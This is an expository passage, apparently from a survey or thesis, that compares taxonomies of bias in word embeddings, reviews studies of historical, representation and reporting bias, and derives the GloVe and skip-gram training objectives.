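| Function | General meaning | In the embedding pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| s | Sampling | Choosing texts |
| r and t | Recording features and labels | Tokenising (splitting the text into words) and counting co-occurrences |
| f | Learned function | Training the vectors |
| k | Evaluation | Running a bias test such as WEAT |
| h | Decision | Using the vectors in an application |

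The order of the stages carries over well, but several of the concepts behind them don't.

Nobody labels the text, so there is no equivalent of the manager who gives unfair ratings. In its most common form, word2vec learns to predict the neighbours of each word, so in "the physicist adjusted his telescope" the word "his" serves as a label for "physicist". GloVe fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur together. In both cases the labels come from the same text as the features, and r and t become a single step.

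It's unclear, however, how to classify the bias that results when writers describe people unfairly, because the answer depends on what the embedding is meant to represent, and makers of embeddings seldom specify this. Suppose a journalist calls assertive women "bossy" and assertive men "confident". If the embedding is meant to represent how people behave, the journalist's words distort the record, which is measurement bias. If it is meant to represent how people write, the corpus records those words accurately, and the prejudice in them is historical bias.

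Tokenising can cause a more ordinary measurement problem, because a word left out of the vocabulary has no vector and so cannot be tested for bias. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods*, a paper from the BIAS project, describes workshops whose participants suggested words and concepts for bias tests. Some of the words were missing from the vocabularies of models for low-resource languages, and the researchers had to substitute similar ones.

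The target population is also uncertain. It could be the people who write, the people they write about, the texts, or the people who will use the resulting application. A newspaper with equal numbers of male and female reporters may still mention men three times as often as women. Its text would represent the sexes equally if the target population is writers, but not if it is the people in the news. Suresh and Guttag define representation bias partly by its effect on the "use population", the people a model is used on, and note that data representative of Boston may not suit Indianapolis. Anyone can download popular embeddings, so there may be hundreds of use populations, most of them unknown to the embeddings' makers.

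Even a sample that matches the population exactly can cause representation bias if a group is small. In a medical data set of adults aged 18 to 40, perhaps 5% are pregnant, so a model has less data about them. Similarly, uncommon first names appear rarely even in a representative sample of English, so their vectors tend to be less reliable.

An embedding also has no f_ideal, because there is no correct vector for "physicist" to compare with the learned one. With heart attacks, a patient either had one or didn't, so a researcher can count how often a model is wrong about women and about men. The definition of learning bias refers to differences in performance, so it is hard to apply to embeddings. Training could exaggerate the link between science and men without making the vectors perform worse at anything.

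Aggregation bias applies more easily to word embeddings, since it comes from using one model for groups that differ, and an embedding has one vector per word for everybody. Suresh and Guttag describe a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. To interpret the posts, the researchers hired people from the community, who recognised that some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper. A model trained on all of Twitter would have missed this.

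The last function, h, is the hardest to apply to word embeddings, because an embedding rarely leads straight to a decision. It is usually fed into another model, such as one that sorts CVs, which has its own sample, measurements, training and test.

### Sorting by part of a language system

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, start from that second model. Their framework covers programs that predict something from text, such as whether a post is hate speech. They call a program biased if it shows either of two disparities with respect to a human attribute A, such as age or gender. In an outcome disparity, the predictions Ŷ follow a different distribution from an ideal one:

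Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

In an error disparity, the size of the error, ε = |Y − Ŷ|, differs between groups i and j:

Q(ε | A_i) ≁ Q(ε | A_j)

The researcher chooses the ideal distribution, but it may be hard to agree on one. For example, people may disagree about whether "he" and "she" should be used for computer scientists equally often or in proportion to the current workforce. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to agree on a direction of change, such as towards equal use.

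They trace these disparities to four origins. Label bias arises when labels differ from the ideal, as when annotators mistake harmless posts by Black writers for hate speech. Selection bias arises when the people who produced the training data differ from the people the program is for. Many grammar tools were trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s and 1990s, and they work best on text by people similar to the newspaper's writers, who were mostly middle-aged white men. Overamplification arises when a model exaggerates a difference in its training data, as the model trained on imSitu's cooking pictures did.

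The fourth origin, semantic bias, applies only to embeddings. It consists of unwanted associations in the vectors, such as doctors being linked more closely to male pronouns than to female ones. Shah and colleagues treat it separately for two reasons. First, the population consists of words in their contexts, so the problem is more about which words occur together than about who wrote the text. Second, people often use pretrained vectors without access to the original corpus, or without the computing resources to process it.

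Shah and colleagues give formulas for label bias, selection bias and overamplification, each comparing two distributions. For semantic bias, they identify only its location, the embedding's parameters (θ_emb). They mention WEAT as one way to measure it but don't specify what the ideal associations would be. They also hold that a model is biased only in relation to a particular application. By that standard, an unused embedding can be an origin of bias without being biased itself.

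*Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) keeps these four origins, linking selection bias to data, label bias to annotation, semantic bias to input representations, and overamplification to models. It adds research design as a fifth source. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages, and about two-thirds of them had no collections of grammatically annotated sentences. Researchers therefore work mostly on English, which produces more English resources and makes English still easier to study. Research design also affects bias tests. A test built on the English words "he" and "she" has no direct Turkish version, because the Turkish pronoun "o" means both.

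*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses broader classes. It distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from institutions and society and includes historical bias; statistical and computational bias, which comes from unrepresentative samples and processing errors; and human bias, which comes from the way people think. A stereotype in an embedding is systemic if it comes from society, and a shortage of text about some group is statistical. A researcher who picks test words that confirm an expectation shows human bias. The statistical class also includes "inherited" bias, which a program acquires from another program whose output it uses. This is how most applications acquire the bias of an embedding.

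### An output for the maker, an input for the user

In the 2019 version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag illustrated historical bias with image searches for "CEO", an example Mehrabi and colleagues also use. In the 2021 version, Suresh and Guttag use word embeddings instead. They cite work by Garg and colleagues on embeddings from different decades and conclude that the vectors reflect the biases of their time. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, treat embeddings as a source of bias in their own right.

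Both can be correct, because they describe different people's positions. An employer might train a program on 1,000 CVs, half of them from women, with fair ratings, so that there is no selection bias or label bias. But the program represents the words in each CV by vectors that someone else trained on news articles, and in these vectors "engineer" is closer to men's names than to women's. The program can pick up this association even though nothing in the CVs or ratings supports it. The association was an output for the maker of the vectors, and its cause may have been society, but it is an input for the employer, who downloaded the vectors.

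In Suresh and Guttag's notation, the maker's f has become part of the employer's r, the function that turns applicants into features. They define measurement bias to include faults in computing features, so under the same framework the employer could call the problem measurement bias and the maker could call it historical bias.

This also explains Hovy and Prabhumoye's puzzling remark that "even balanced, well-labelled data sets contain bias", for which they give embeddings as the reason. The user's data set is balanced, but the embedding brings in bias from its training corpus, which nobody balanced. They also mention that language models learn to predict the most likely next word, and so represent the world as it is instead of as people would like it to be, which comes close to calling the bias historical.

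"Historical bias" is a riskier label than "semantic bias" because it attributes the association to a cause, and that attribution could be wrong, while "semantic bias" applies whatever the cause. Historical bias is defined as the bias that remains when sampling and measurement are perfect, but no corpus of news articles or web pages is a perfect sample of what people write. Part of the association might therefore come from the choice of texts, or from training. This is compatible with Suresh and Guttag's taxonomy, since they say that their categories can overlap, but their example doesn't show how much of the bias is historical.

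Studies of embeddings use the labels loosely as well. *A World Full of Stereotypes?* attributes the problem to "historical bias encoded inside the data", while *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* uses "algorithmic bias" in its title. The second study analysed seven sets of vectors that other people had trained. Measuring finished vectors can show that an association exists, but not that the algorithm added it, as "algorithmic bias" in the narrow sense requires. The study also sorted 28 earlier papers on embeddings by the kind of bias they mention, such as gender or race, which divides the subject by who is affected instead of by cause.

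### Causes without harms

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues examined 146 papers on "bias" in language processing, of which 54 were about embeddings, the most common subject. They mainly object that most authors don't explain which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They give three findings that researchers have all called "racial bias": African American names lie closer to unpleasant words in an embedding, programs that judge emotion score sentences differently depending on the names in them, and programs that detect abuse rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first two concern people mentioned in a text, but the third concerns the people who write it, who face a different harm because a website may delete their posts.

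There is a similar gap between the papers' aims and methods. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm, such as unfair treatment of job applicants, as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues find this especially common in work on embeddings, where researchers tend to justify measurements on vectors by their imagined effects on tasks such as CV screening. They quote Brunet and colleagues, who warn that embeddings in translation or hiring may perpetuate "problematic biases" but don't specify which ones.

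A list of causes can be complete without identifying who is harmed. "Semantic bias", for example, covers the association of insects with unpleasant words as well as that of African American names, unless someone adds which associations are unacceptable. Blodgett and colleagues are less critical of surveys and frameworks, of which they count 20, than of other papers. Surveys and frameworks often name the people harmed, and they treat stereotyping as a harm in itself. Blodgett and colleagues also complain that most papers consider too few sources of bias, usually only a system's predictions and perhaps its data, and ignore choices such as how to define the task. This complaint is a reason to want better taxonomies of causes.

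Blodgett and colleagues include a case that does not fit well into any stage of a pipeline. According to a story they take from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, an employee working on Apple's voice assistant Siri asked why the team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English but not African-American English. The boss answered that Apple's products were for the premium market. That decision came before anyone collected data, and it excluded a group whose poverty, as they point out, is partly the result of discrimination. The label "representation bias" could describe the outcome but would leave out the reason for it.

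The argument for sorting biases by cause is that it helps people choose a repair. Shah and colleagues argue that a method for one kind of bias often doesn't work on another, and that researchers who treat only the symptoms will keep rediscovering the same problem. For selection bias, they recommend resampling or reweighting the data. For label bias, they recommend retraining the annotators, which would not help a word embedding because it is trained without annotators. For semantic bias, they recommend retraining or adjusting the vectors, treating gendered words rather than people as the population to balance. Suresh and Guttag use their functions to make the same case, but decline to provide a checklist of remedies because it might suggest that a general set of solutions exists.

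Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, doubt that technical repair can succeed. They trace bias in language programs to five centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia, and conclude that the only way to remove it is to address these social problems. This is plausible for the historical part of an embedding's bias, since future corpora will keep reintroducing it. It is less plausible for any part that training adds. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with overamplification, in which a model can exaggerate a difference even if the annotators, data collectors and programmers are all free of prejudice. An error like this might be removed by changing the algorithm, but not by changing society. The right remedy therefore depends largely on how much of an embedding's bias is historical and how much training adds.

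Repairing a bias requires both approaches. Its cause helps an engineer decide where to intervene, but the engineer also needs to know who is harmed to decide whether to intervene and to check afterwards whether the repair helped.

### Which taxonomies are in use now

Suresh and Guttag's stages are still a common starting point. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, build on them and add two sources of bias for newer systems. Retrieval bias arises when a program looks up documents before it answers and finds mostly those in well-resourced languages. If someone asks about welfare benefits in Santali, an Indian language with little digital text, the program may answer from an English document or not answer. Memory bias arises when a program stores a guess about a person, such as "likely low income", and later treats it as a fact.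 Retrieval bias matters for embeddings because programs often find documents by comparing vectors.

Darapaneni and colleagues say that their first seven sources follow Suresh and Guttag, but they leave out evaluation bias and include labelling bias, which Suresh and Guttag count as measurement bias. They announce nine sources but list ten; the extra one is feedback. They write that the classical taxonomy stops at the model, although it includes deployment bias, which arises beyond the model. For embeddings, omitting evaluation bias is the most serious change, because it leaves no category for a badly designed WEAT.

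Work on language processing tends to use the division by parts. *An LLM-based methodology for the automatic detection of bias* lists five types that match those of Hovy and Prabhumoye and puts word embeddings under "representation". Here the term means the form in which a program receives words, whereas Suresh and Guttag's "representation bias" means a shortage of data about a group. The two ways of dividing the subject can also be used together. Baumann's University of Zurich doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), studies types of bias in isolation and then classifies the feedback loops that amplify them.

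The table below applies each taxonomy's definitions to the embedding pipeline. It has no column for repair because none of these taxonomies has a separate type for bias that enters during repair. In the rows for Shah and colleagues and for Hovy and Prabhumoye, the last column refers to the user's own data and model.

| Taxonomy | Society | Choosing texts | Counting | Training | Testing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
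| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing | Pre-existing | Technical | Technical | Pre-existing | Emergent |
| Danks and London | Training data | Training data | Algorithmic focus | Algorithmic processing | Interpretation | Transfer context, interpretation |
| Suresh and Guttag, 2019 | Historical | Representation | Measurement | Aggregation | Evaluation | None |
| Suresh and Guttag, 2021 | Historical | Representation | Measurement | Aggregation, learning | Evaluation | Deployment |
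| Shah and colleagues | Semantic | Semantic | Semantic | Semantic | None | Selection, label, overamplification |
| Hovy and Prabhumoye | Semantic | Semantic, research design | Semantic | Semantic | Research design | Selection, label, overamplification |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Systemic | Statistical | Statistical | Statistical | Statistical, human | Statistical (inherited), human |
| Darapaneni and colleagues | Historical | Representation | Measurement | Aggregation, learning | None | Labelling, retrieval, memory, deployment, feedback |

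## Bias that comes from society and from the choice of texts

A prominent machine learning researcher started a heated debate on Twitter by commenting that systems go wrong because "data is biased". Suresh and Guttag don't think the statement is necessarily false, but they object that it treats data as fixed and separate from the process that produced it. For word embeddings, the phrase can refer to three problems: society may be unequal (historical bias), the texts may be an unrepresentative selection (representation or population bias), and writers may mention some facts far more often than others (reporting bias).

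In an invented example, a country has 100 nurses, of whom 88 are women. If a corpus mentions each nurse once and always gives the nurse's gender, 88% of the nurses in it are women, and the link between "nurse" and women is purely historical bias. If instead nine tenths of the mentions come from old novels in which 98% of nurses are women, and one tenth from recent news with the true share, women make up 97% of the nurses in the corpus. The extra nine points come from the choice of texts. Reporting bias can arise even if the selection is fair. If writers assume that readers will picture a nurse as a woman, they might mention the gender of all 12 men but of only 22 women. Women are then 22 of the 34 nurses whose gender is given, or 65%, so the reporting bias hides part of the historical bias.

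### Associations shared by people and vectors

The broadest evidence for historical bias comes from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who ran WEAT on word lists from published Implicit Association Tests. Because psychologists had already chosen the words, the researchers could not pick ones that suited their argument. Four of the tests had these results:

| Association | People tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in vectors |
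|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant ones | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The sizes in the two columns are not comparable, but the direction is the same in every row. The researchers also tested names from a hiring experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 CVs to employers and varied only the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the vectors, those names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50.

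Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated all their tests on the word2vec vectors from Google News, and every result was again significant. The gender associations of occupation words had a correlation of 0.88 between the two embeddings. Two algorithms and two corpora are unlikely to produce the same pattern by accident, so the cause is probably something the texts share, such as their writers' culture. But both corpora are in English, and the web text may be disproportionately American.

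Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest that people may acquire prejudice just by learning a language, and they want researchers to rule this out before looking for other explanations. Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, says this confuses correlation with causation, since bias in language doesn't show that the bias began there. People may write what they already think. The dispute matters less for classifying an embedding's bias, because on either view the association existed before anyone trained the vectors.

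### A century of text and the US census

Employment statistics can be used to check word associations without relying on anyone's opinions. The female associations of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jordan, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the names' female associations and the share of women among people with each name.

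Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, extended the comparison over time. They used a separate set of word2vec vectors for each decade of the twentieth century from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had trained on books and other historical texts. To score an occupation, they averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "her" into one vector for women, did the same for men, and compared the distances:

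bias(w) = ‖w − v_men‖ − ‖w − v_women‖

A positive score means the word w is closer to the women's vector. The scores were compared with the log proportion of women in each occupation, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of women. The log proportion is 0 when half the workers are women and about −2.0 when 12% are.

In the Google News vectors, which Garg and colleagues used for the present day, the log proportion for 2015 explained 46% of the variation in the scores. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, well below the 0.90 in the earlier study. The reason for the gap is unclear because the two studies used different occupations and scoring methods, and their main vectors came from different corpora and algorithms.

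In the historical vectors, occupations' scores were significantly correlated with women's share of employment in every decade, and the relationship hardly changed. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce with about 12% women in any decade. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved towards zero as women's share of these occupations grew. This is better evidence of historical bias than a single correlation, because the algorithm was the same throughout and a fixed feature of training could not have produced a trend that follows the census. A change in the kinds of text could have, but the corpus was designed for comparisons across decades.

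Garg and colleagues also studied adjectives, which, unlike occupations, can't be compared with census data. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but not among the top 100 in 1990. Words about intelligence became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words about appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames in 1910 included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". Garg and colleagues warn that rankings of individual words are noisy. A link between "nurse" and women might neutrally record who worked as nurses, but these associations can't be a neutral record of facts. Historical bias in an embedding therefore includes the prejudices of the time as well as its division of labour.

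### What a match with employment leaves open

Garg and colleagues found that the line relating scores to employment passes through zero, so occupations with equal numbers of women and men have almost no gender association. This shows that the zero point is about right. Their conclusion that the vectors match the size of the imbalance as well as its direction goes too far, because a distance between vectors has no natural unit. A score of −0.05 corresponds to 12% only because the researchers fitted a line to these data.

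*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compares the gender balance of 685 occupations in text, images and US labour statistics on a scale from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). The labour statistics averaged 0.08, which corresponds to 54% men. The Google News vectors averaged 0, significantly less male, while the top results in Google Images averaged 0.15, more male than the labour statistics. The text average depends on the researchers' choice to stretch the scores so that the most female and most male categories fell at −1 and 1, but they report similar results with other scaling methods. An embedding can therefore rank occupations by gender quite accurately and still be wrong about the overall gender balance.

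The vectors also reflect beliefs about jobs, not only who does them. Garg and colleagues compared the vectors with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The ratings alone explained 66% of the variation in the vectors' scores, while employment alone explained 41% for the same occupations. In a regression that included both, only the ratings still predicted the scores. Where the vectors leaned further towards women than employment would predict, the ratings tended to do so too (a correlation of 0.65). Part of the ratings' advantage may be technical. The crowd workers rated the occupation words themselves, whereas the researchers had to match census categories to single words by hand, and imprecise matches would weaken the link with employment. But the correlation of 0.65 suggests that the text also contains stereotypes.

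A match with employment also does not show that the corpus represents speakers fairly. A newspaper staffed entirely by men could correctly report that most nurses are women, and vectors trained on its articles would do well on this test. Garg and colleagues caution that text published in 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes at the time.

### Whose texts are in the corpus

The name tests contain a small example of representation bias. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to leave out several African American names that were too rare even in a corpus of 840 billion words, so their result applies only to names that web writers use fairly often. Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out of their study entirely because they identified ethnic groups by surname, and their procedure produced almost identical lists for Black and white Americans. A better corpus would not have removed this limitation,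 which came from the test.

A group can also be missing from the people who wrote the corpus. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example "That was a sick performance!", which expresses praise from a teenager and disgust from someone in their eighties. An embedding has only one vector for "sick", and the group that writes more of the corpus has more influence on that vector.

To measure this kind of bias, researchers need to know who wrote the texts, but for the largest corpora they usually don't. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (2022) used vectors from the May 2017 edition of Common Crawl, which has over 630 billion words from 2.96 billion web pages. The corpus's contents are undocumented, but they are probably mostly in English and range from blogs to government sites. The study found that 30 words for people in general, such as "individual" and "humanity", were closer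 to words for men than to words for women. Writers may treat men as the default kind of person, which would be historical bias, or the pages may contain more text by or about men, which could be representation bias. Researchers can't tell how much each contributes without knowing what is in the corpus.

Another approach is to keep the algorithm the same and change the corpus. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) used vectors trained with fastText, a variant of word2vec, on Wikipedia in 82 languages and Common Crawl in 75. It used WEAT to measure how strongly the vectors linked men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. These stereotypes were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. This makes it hard to treat the size of an association as a measure of inequality, because women are not generally worse off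 relative to men in rich countries than in poor ones.

Because the algorithm was the same, training is unlikely to explain these differences, but the choice of texts is only one of the remaining possible explanations. The languages also differ, and some mark gender on nouns. The word lists were translated from English, and a translated word may have different associations from the original. Comparing texts within one language avoids both problems. Brunet and colleagues' *New York Times* vectors scored higher on the science and arts test than their Simple English Wikipedia vectors, but the gap was not much larger than the variation between training runs on the same text.

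Garg and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by training GloVe vectors on the *New York Times* in three-year windows between 1988 and 2005. Words for Islam, such as "mosque", were always closer to words about terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The newspaper, language and algorithm stayed the same, so the gap probably grew because the paper's coverage changed. But the amount of coverage after an attack is a poor measure of how violent a religion's members are.

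### What writers mention and what they leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Motorcycles crashed 101,474 times in the United States that year and planes 83 times, but plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

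They give two main reasons for reporting bias. People leave out what their readers already know, in line with a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described, and they write about what interests them. What readers know and what interests writers both vary with the kind of text. Sports pages, for example, cover more matches than crimes. Choosing different texts therefore also changes the reporting bias.

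Colour words show how large the effect can be. Hal Daumé's 2016 blog post *Language bias and black sheep* reported that "black sheep" is about 25 times as common as "white sheep" in English. In German the ratio is 12 to 1, while in Korean the phrase for "white sheep" is more common. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found "green banana" far more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. It also found that writers gave a colour in 5.6% of mentions of things with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of things that can be any colour, such as shirts.

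If gender worked like colour, writers would say "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but rarely "male carpenter" or "female nurse". Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested this on 119 billion words from the discussion site Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia. They counted how often words such as "male" or "female" modified 37 occupation nouns and compared the counts with American labour statistics for 2023. They measured how lopsided an occupation is as

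1 − H(G | J = j)

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a worker's gender G in occupation j. The measure is 0 for an evenly split occupation and 1 for one with a single gender. It comes to 0.47 whether 88% of the workers are women or 88% are men.

Lopsidedness had little to do with how writers mention gender, with correlations of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia in the test of the colour theory. The share of women mattered instead. On Reddit, writers added "male" more often to occupations with a larger share of women (a correlation of 0.42), as the colour theory predicts. But they also added "female" more often to these occupations (0.50), the opposite of what the theory predicts. Ju and colleagues suggest that people see jobs done mostly by women as "more gendered", so gender comes to mind whenever they write about those jobs.

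This makes reporting bias hard to correct, because an engineer can't assume that text understates whatever is typical. The result may also depend on which phrases one counts. A reader of Daumé's post searched Google's book data and found that "she is a nurse" is far more common than "he is a nurse", although "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse" in the comparison by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Other co-occurrences don't indicate the worker's gender. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example of "he went to the doctor", which a simple count would include as evidence of a male doctor.

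Embeddings combine all these contexts, so they don't necessarily copy a misleading phrase count. Adam Kalai, one of Bolukbasi's co-authors, replied to Daumé that "sheep" is closer to "white" than to "black" in the Google News vectors. That example covers only one word. There is more evidence on language models, which predict words from longer contexts. Paik and colleagues compared several models with people's judgements of the colours of 521 objects, and the models' answers matched the skewed colours in text more closely than the judgements. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models were better than raw text at estimating common things that people seldom mention, but overestimated very rare ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that much larger models overcame some of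 the bias in colours. None of these studies measured how much reporting bias contributes to the gender of an occupation word in an embedding, so nobody can subtract it from a WEAT score.

### Whether an accurate association is a bias

Some researchers treat an association that matches the world as knowledge. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A historian who wanted to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work would need the stereotypes in the vectors. James Zou, who worked on both Bolukbasi's and Garg's studies, told Stanford News (2018) that researchers can remove stereotypes from embeddings or keep them as a "historical lens". Some measures of bias rely on a similar view. *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models* (2025) compares the share of each gender in a model's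 output with an expected share. If the expected share is the real one, a model that makes 88% of nurses women counts as unbiased in a country where 88% of nurses are women.

Those who hold the opposing view judge an association by what happens when a system reproduces it. Suresh and Guttag's definition of historical bias requires a harmful outcome but not an error, and Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias "inherently normative", meaning that it always involves a judgement about what is acceptable. Daumé adds that nobody thinks "nurse" means "female", so vectors that are supposed to represent meaning have picked up something else. His sheep example also shows that text is an unreliable guide to real-world correlations, which weakens the reply that the two are at least correlated in the world.

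Machine translation can produce false sentences from accurate statistics. In 2016, Google Translate turned Turkish sentences with the genderless pronoun "o" into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested their 50 occupation words and got "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, almost exactly as the vectors' gender associations predicted. If 60% of doctors are men, a program that always writes "he" is wrong about the other 40%, all of whom are women.

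The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues agree that stereotypes are bad in a program that rates job applicants. They would leave the vectors alone and correct how the program uses them, partly because ideas of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. Schmidt thinks their paper can be read as a case for removing bias when people use vectors, not when they publish them. But he worries that telling engineers to consult ethicists first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing, and he thinks engineers can see without an ethicist's help that a job recommendation program needs correcting.

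The defence of accurate associations also applies only to the part of an association that reflects who does which job. It doesn't cover the part that follows stereotypes instead of employment, or the association between "barbaric" and Asian surnames. Since an embedding mixes all of these in the same numbers, a good correlation with the census doesn't justify keeping everything.

### Whether better data can remove it

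Elsafoury and Abercrombie doubt technical fixes for bias, including fixes to the data. They borrow the term "New Jim Code" from Ruha Benjamin, who uses it for technologies that reproduce existing inequalities while seeming more objective than older forms of discrimination. They argue that even the choice of texts has social causes. Most developers come from well-represented groups and are less likely to notice who is missing from a corpus, and companies face few consequences for the omission.

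Historical and representation bias may not be independent. If African American names are rare in a web corpus, the reason may be partly how researchers collected the pages and partly who had the time, money and audience to write them. Collecting more pages in the same way would not remove the second cause.

Changing the data can still reduce bias. The historical vectors differ from decade to decade because their texts differ, so an engineer who replaces texts from the 1950s with texts from the 1990s will get weaker gender associations without changing society. Elsafoury and Abercrombie themselves recommend more diverse data, government regulation, and social scientists on research teams. But the newer texts have weaker gender associations only because society changed first. Garg and colleagues found that the gender associations of adjectives shifted most sharply between the 1960s and the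 1970s, at the height of the women's movement in the United States.

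## Bias that comes from the training algorithm

Mehrabi and colleagues define algorithmic bias as bias that the algorithm adds to its input. Finding it in an embedding requires knowing how training uses the co-occurrences in a corpus. GloVe and word2vec both fit vectors to co-occurrences but weight and correct them differently.

### The GloVe loss

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from a table of how often words occur near each other and is designed around ratios of probabilities. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to occur near "steam" as near "ice". The ratio was close to 1 for "water" and "fashion", which don't distinguish ice from steam. With "she" and "he" in place of "ice" and "steam", the same ratio measures gender association, so a method that preserves such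 ratios will also preserve gender associations.

Training adjusts the vectors to make the following loss as small as possible:

J = Σ f(X_ij) · (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. Each word has two vectors, w for when it is in the middle of the window and u for when it is a neighbour. As Brunet and colleagues note, the two are equivalent when the window is symmetric, and they differ only because training starts them at different random values. The product w_i · u_j has to capture how strongly the two words are associated. The terms b_i and c_j are single numbers that can account for some words being common near everything. The target is log X_ij rather than X_ij because raw counts can span eight or nine orders of magnitude.

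The weight f(X_ij) is (X_ij / 100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts. Rare pairs get less weight because their counts are noisy, and pairs that never occur get none. In an invented example, "nurse" occurs 60 times near "she" and 20 times near "he". The target for "nurse" and "she" is log 60, or 4.09. If the first three terms in the bracket add up to 3.80, the error is 0.29 and the weight is 0.68, so the pair adds about 0.06 to the loss. The same error for "nurse" and "he" would add less than half as much, because the weight for a count of 20 is 0.30.

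### The skip-gram objective

There are two versions of word2vec. Skip-gram predicts a word's neighbours from the word, and CBOW (continuous bag of words) predicts the word from its neighbours. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, define the skip-gram objective as the average of log p(j | i) over every word i in the text and every neighbour j in its window. Training tries to make this average as large as possible, which means giving a high probability to the neighbours that really occur. The basic formula for the probability is:

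p(j | i) = exp(w_i · u_j) / Σ exp(w_i · u_v)

The numerator is large when the two vectors point the same way. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every word v in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 to 10 million words, that sum takes too long to compute for every pair.

Mikolov and colleagues therefore replaced the prediction with an easier task, called negative sampling, in which the model learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. For each real pair, the objective becomes:

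log σ(w_i · u_j) + Σ log σ(−w_i · u_n)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The first term is large when the model gives the real pair a high probability of being real. The sum covers k fake pairs, each combining word i with a word n drawn at random. It is large when the model gives these pairs a low probability of being real. Mikolov and colleagues recommend a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones.

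"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" compares three ways to draw the random words used in negative sampling. Each word's chance of being drawn can be equal, proportional to its frequency, or proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4. The last option worked best on every task tested. This choice affects how strongly the embedding associates "nurse" with women, even though it has no obvious connection with gender.

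### What skip-gram converges on

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked out the best value of w_i · u_j for a pair of words if training could set each product freely. To extend the invented "nurse" example, suppose that "she" has 1,000 total co-occurrences, "he" has 2,000, "nurse" has 200 and the whole corpus has 100,000.

With one fake pair for every real one, and random words drawn in proportion to their frequency, "nurse" and "she" should turn up as a fake pair 200 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 2 times. They turn up as a real pair 60 times. If x stands for the product of their vectors, their share of the objective is:

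60 log σ(x) + 2 log σ(−x)

This is largest when e^x = 60 / 2 = 30, so the best x is log 30, or 3.40. "Nurse" and "he" turn up 20 times as a real pair and 4 times as a fake one, so their best product is log 5, or 1.61. The general solution is:

w_i · u_j = log( X_ij · N / (X_i · X_j) ) − log k

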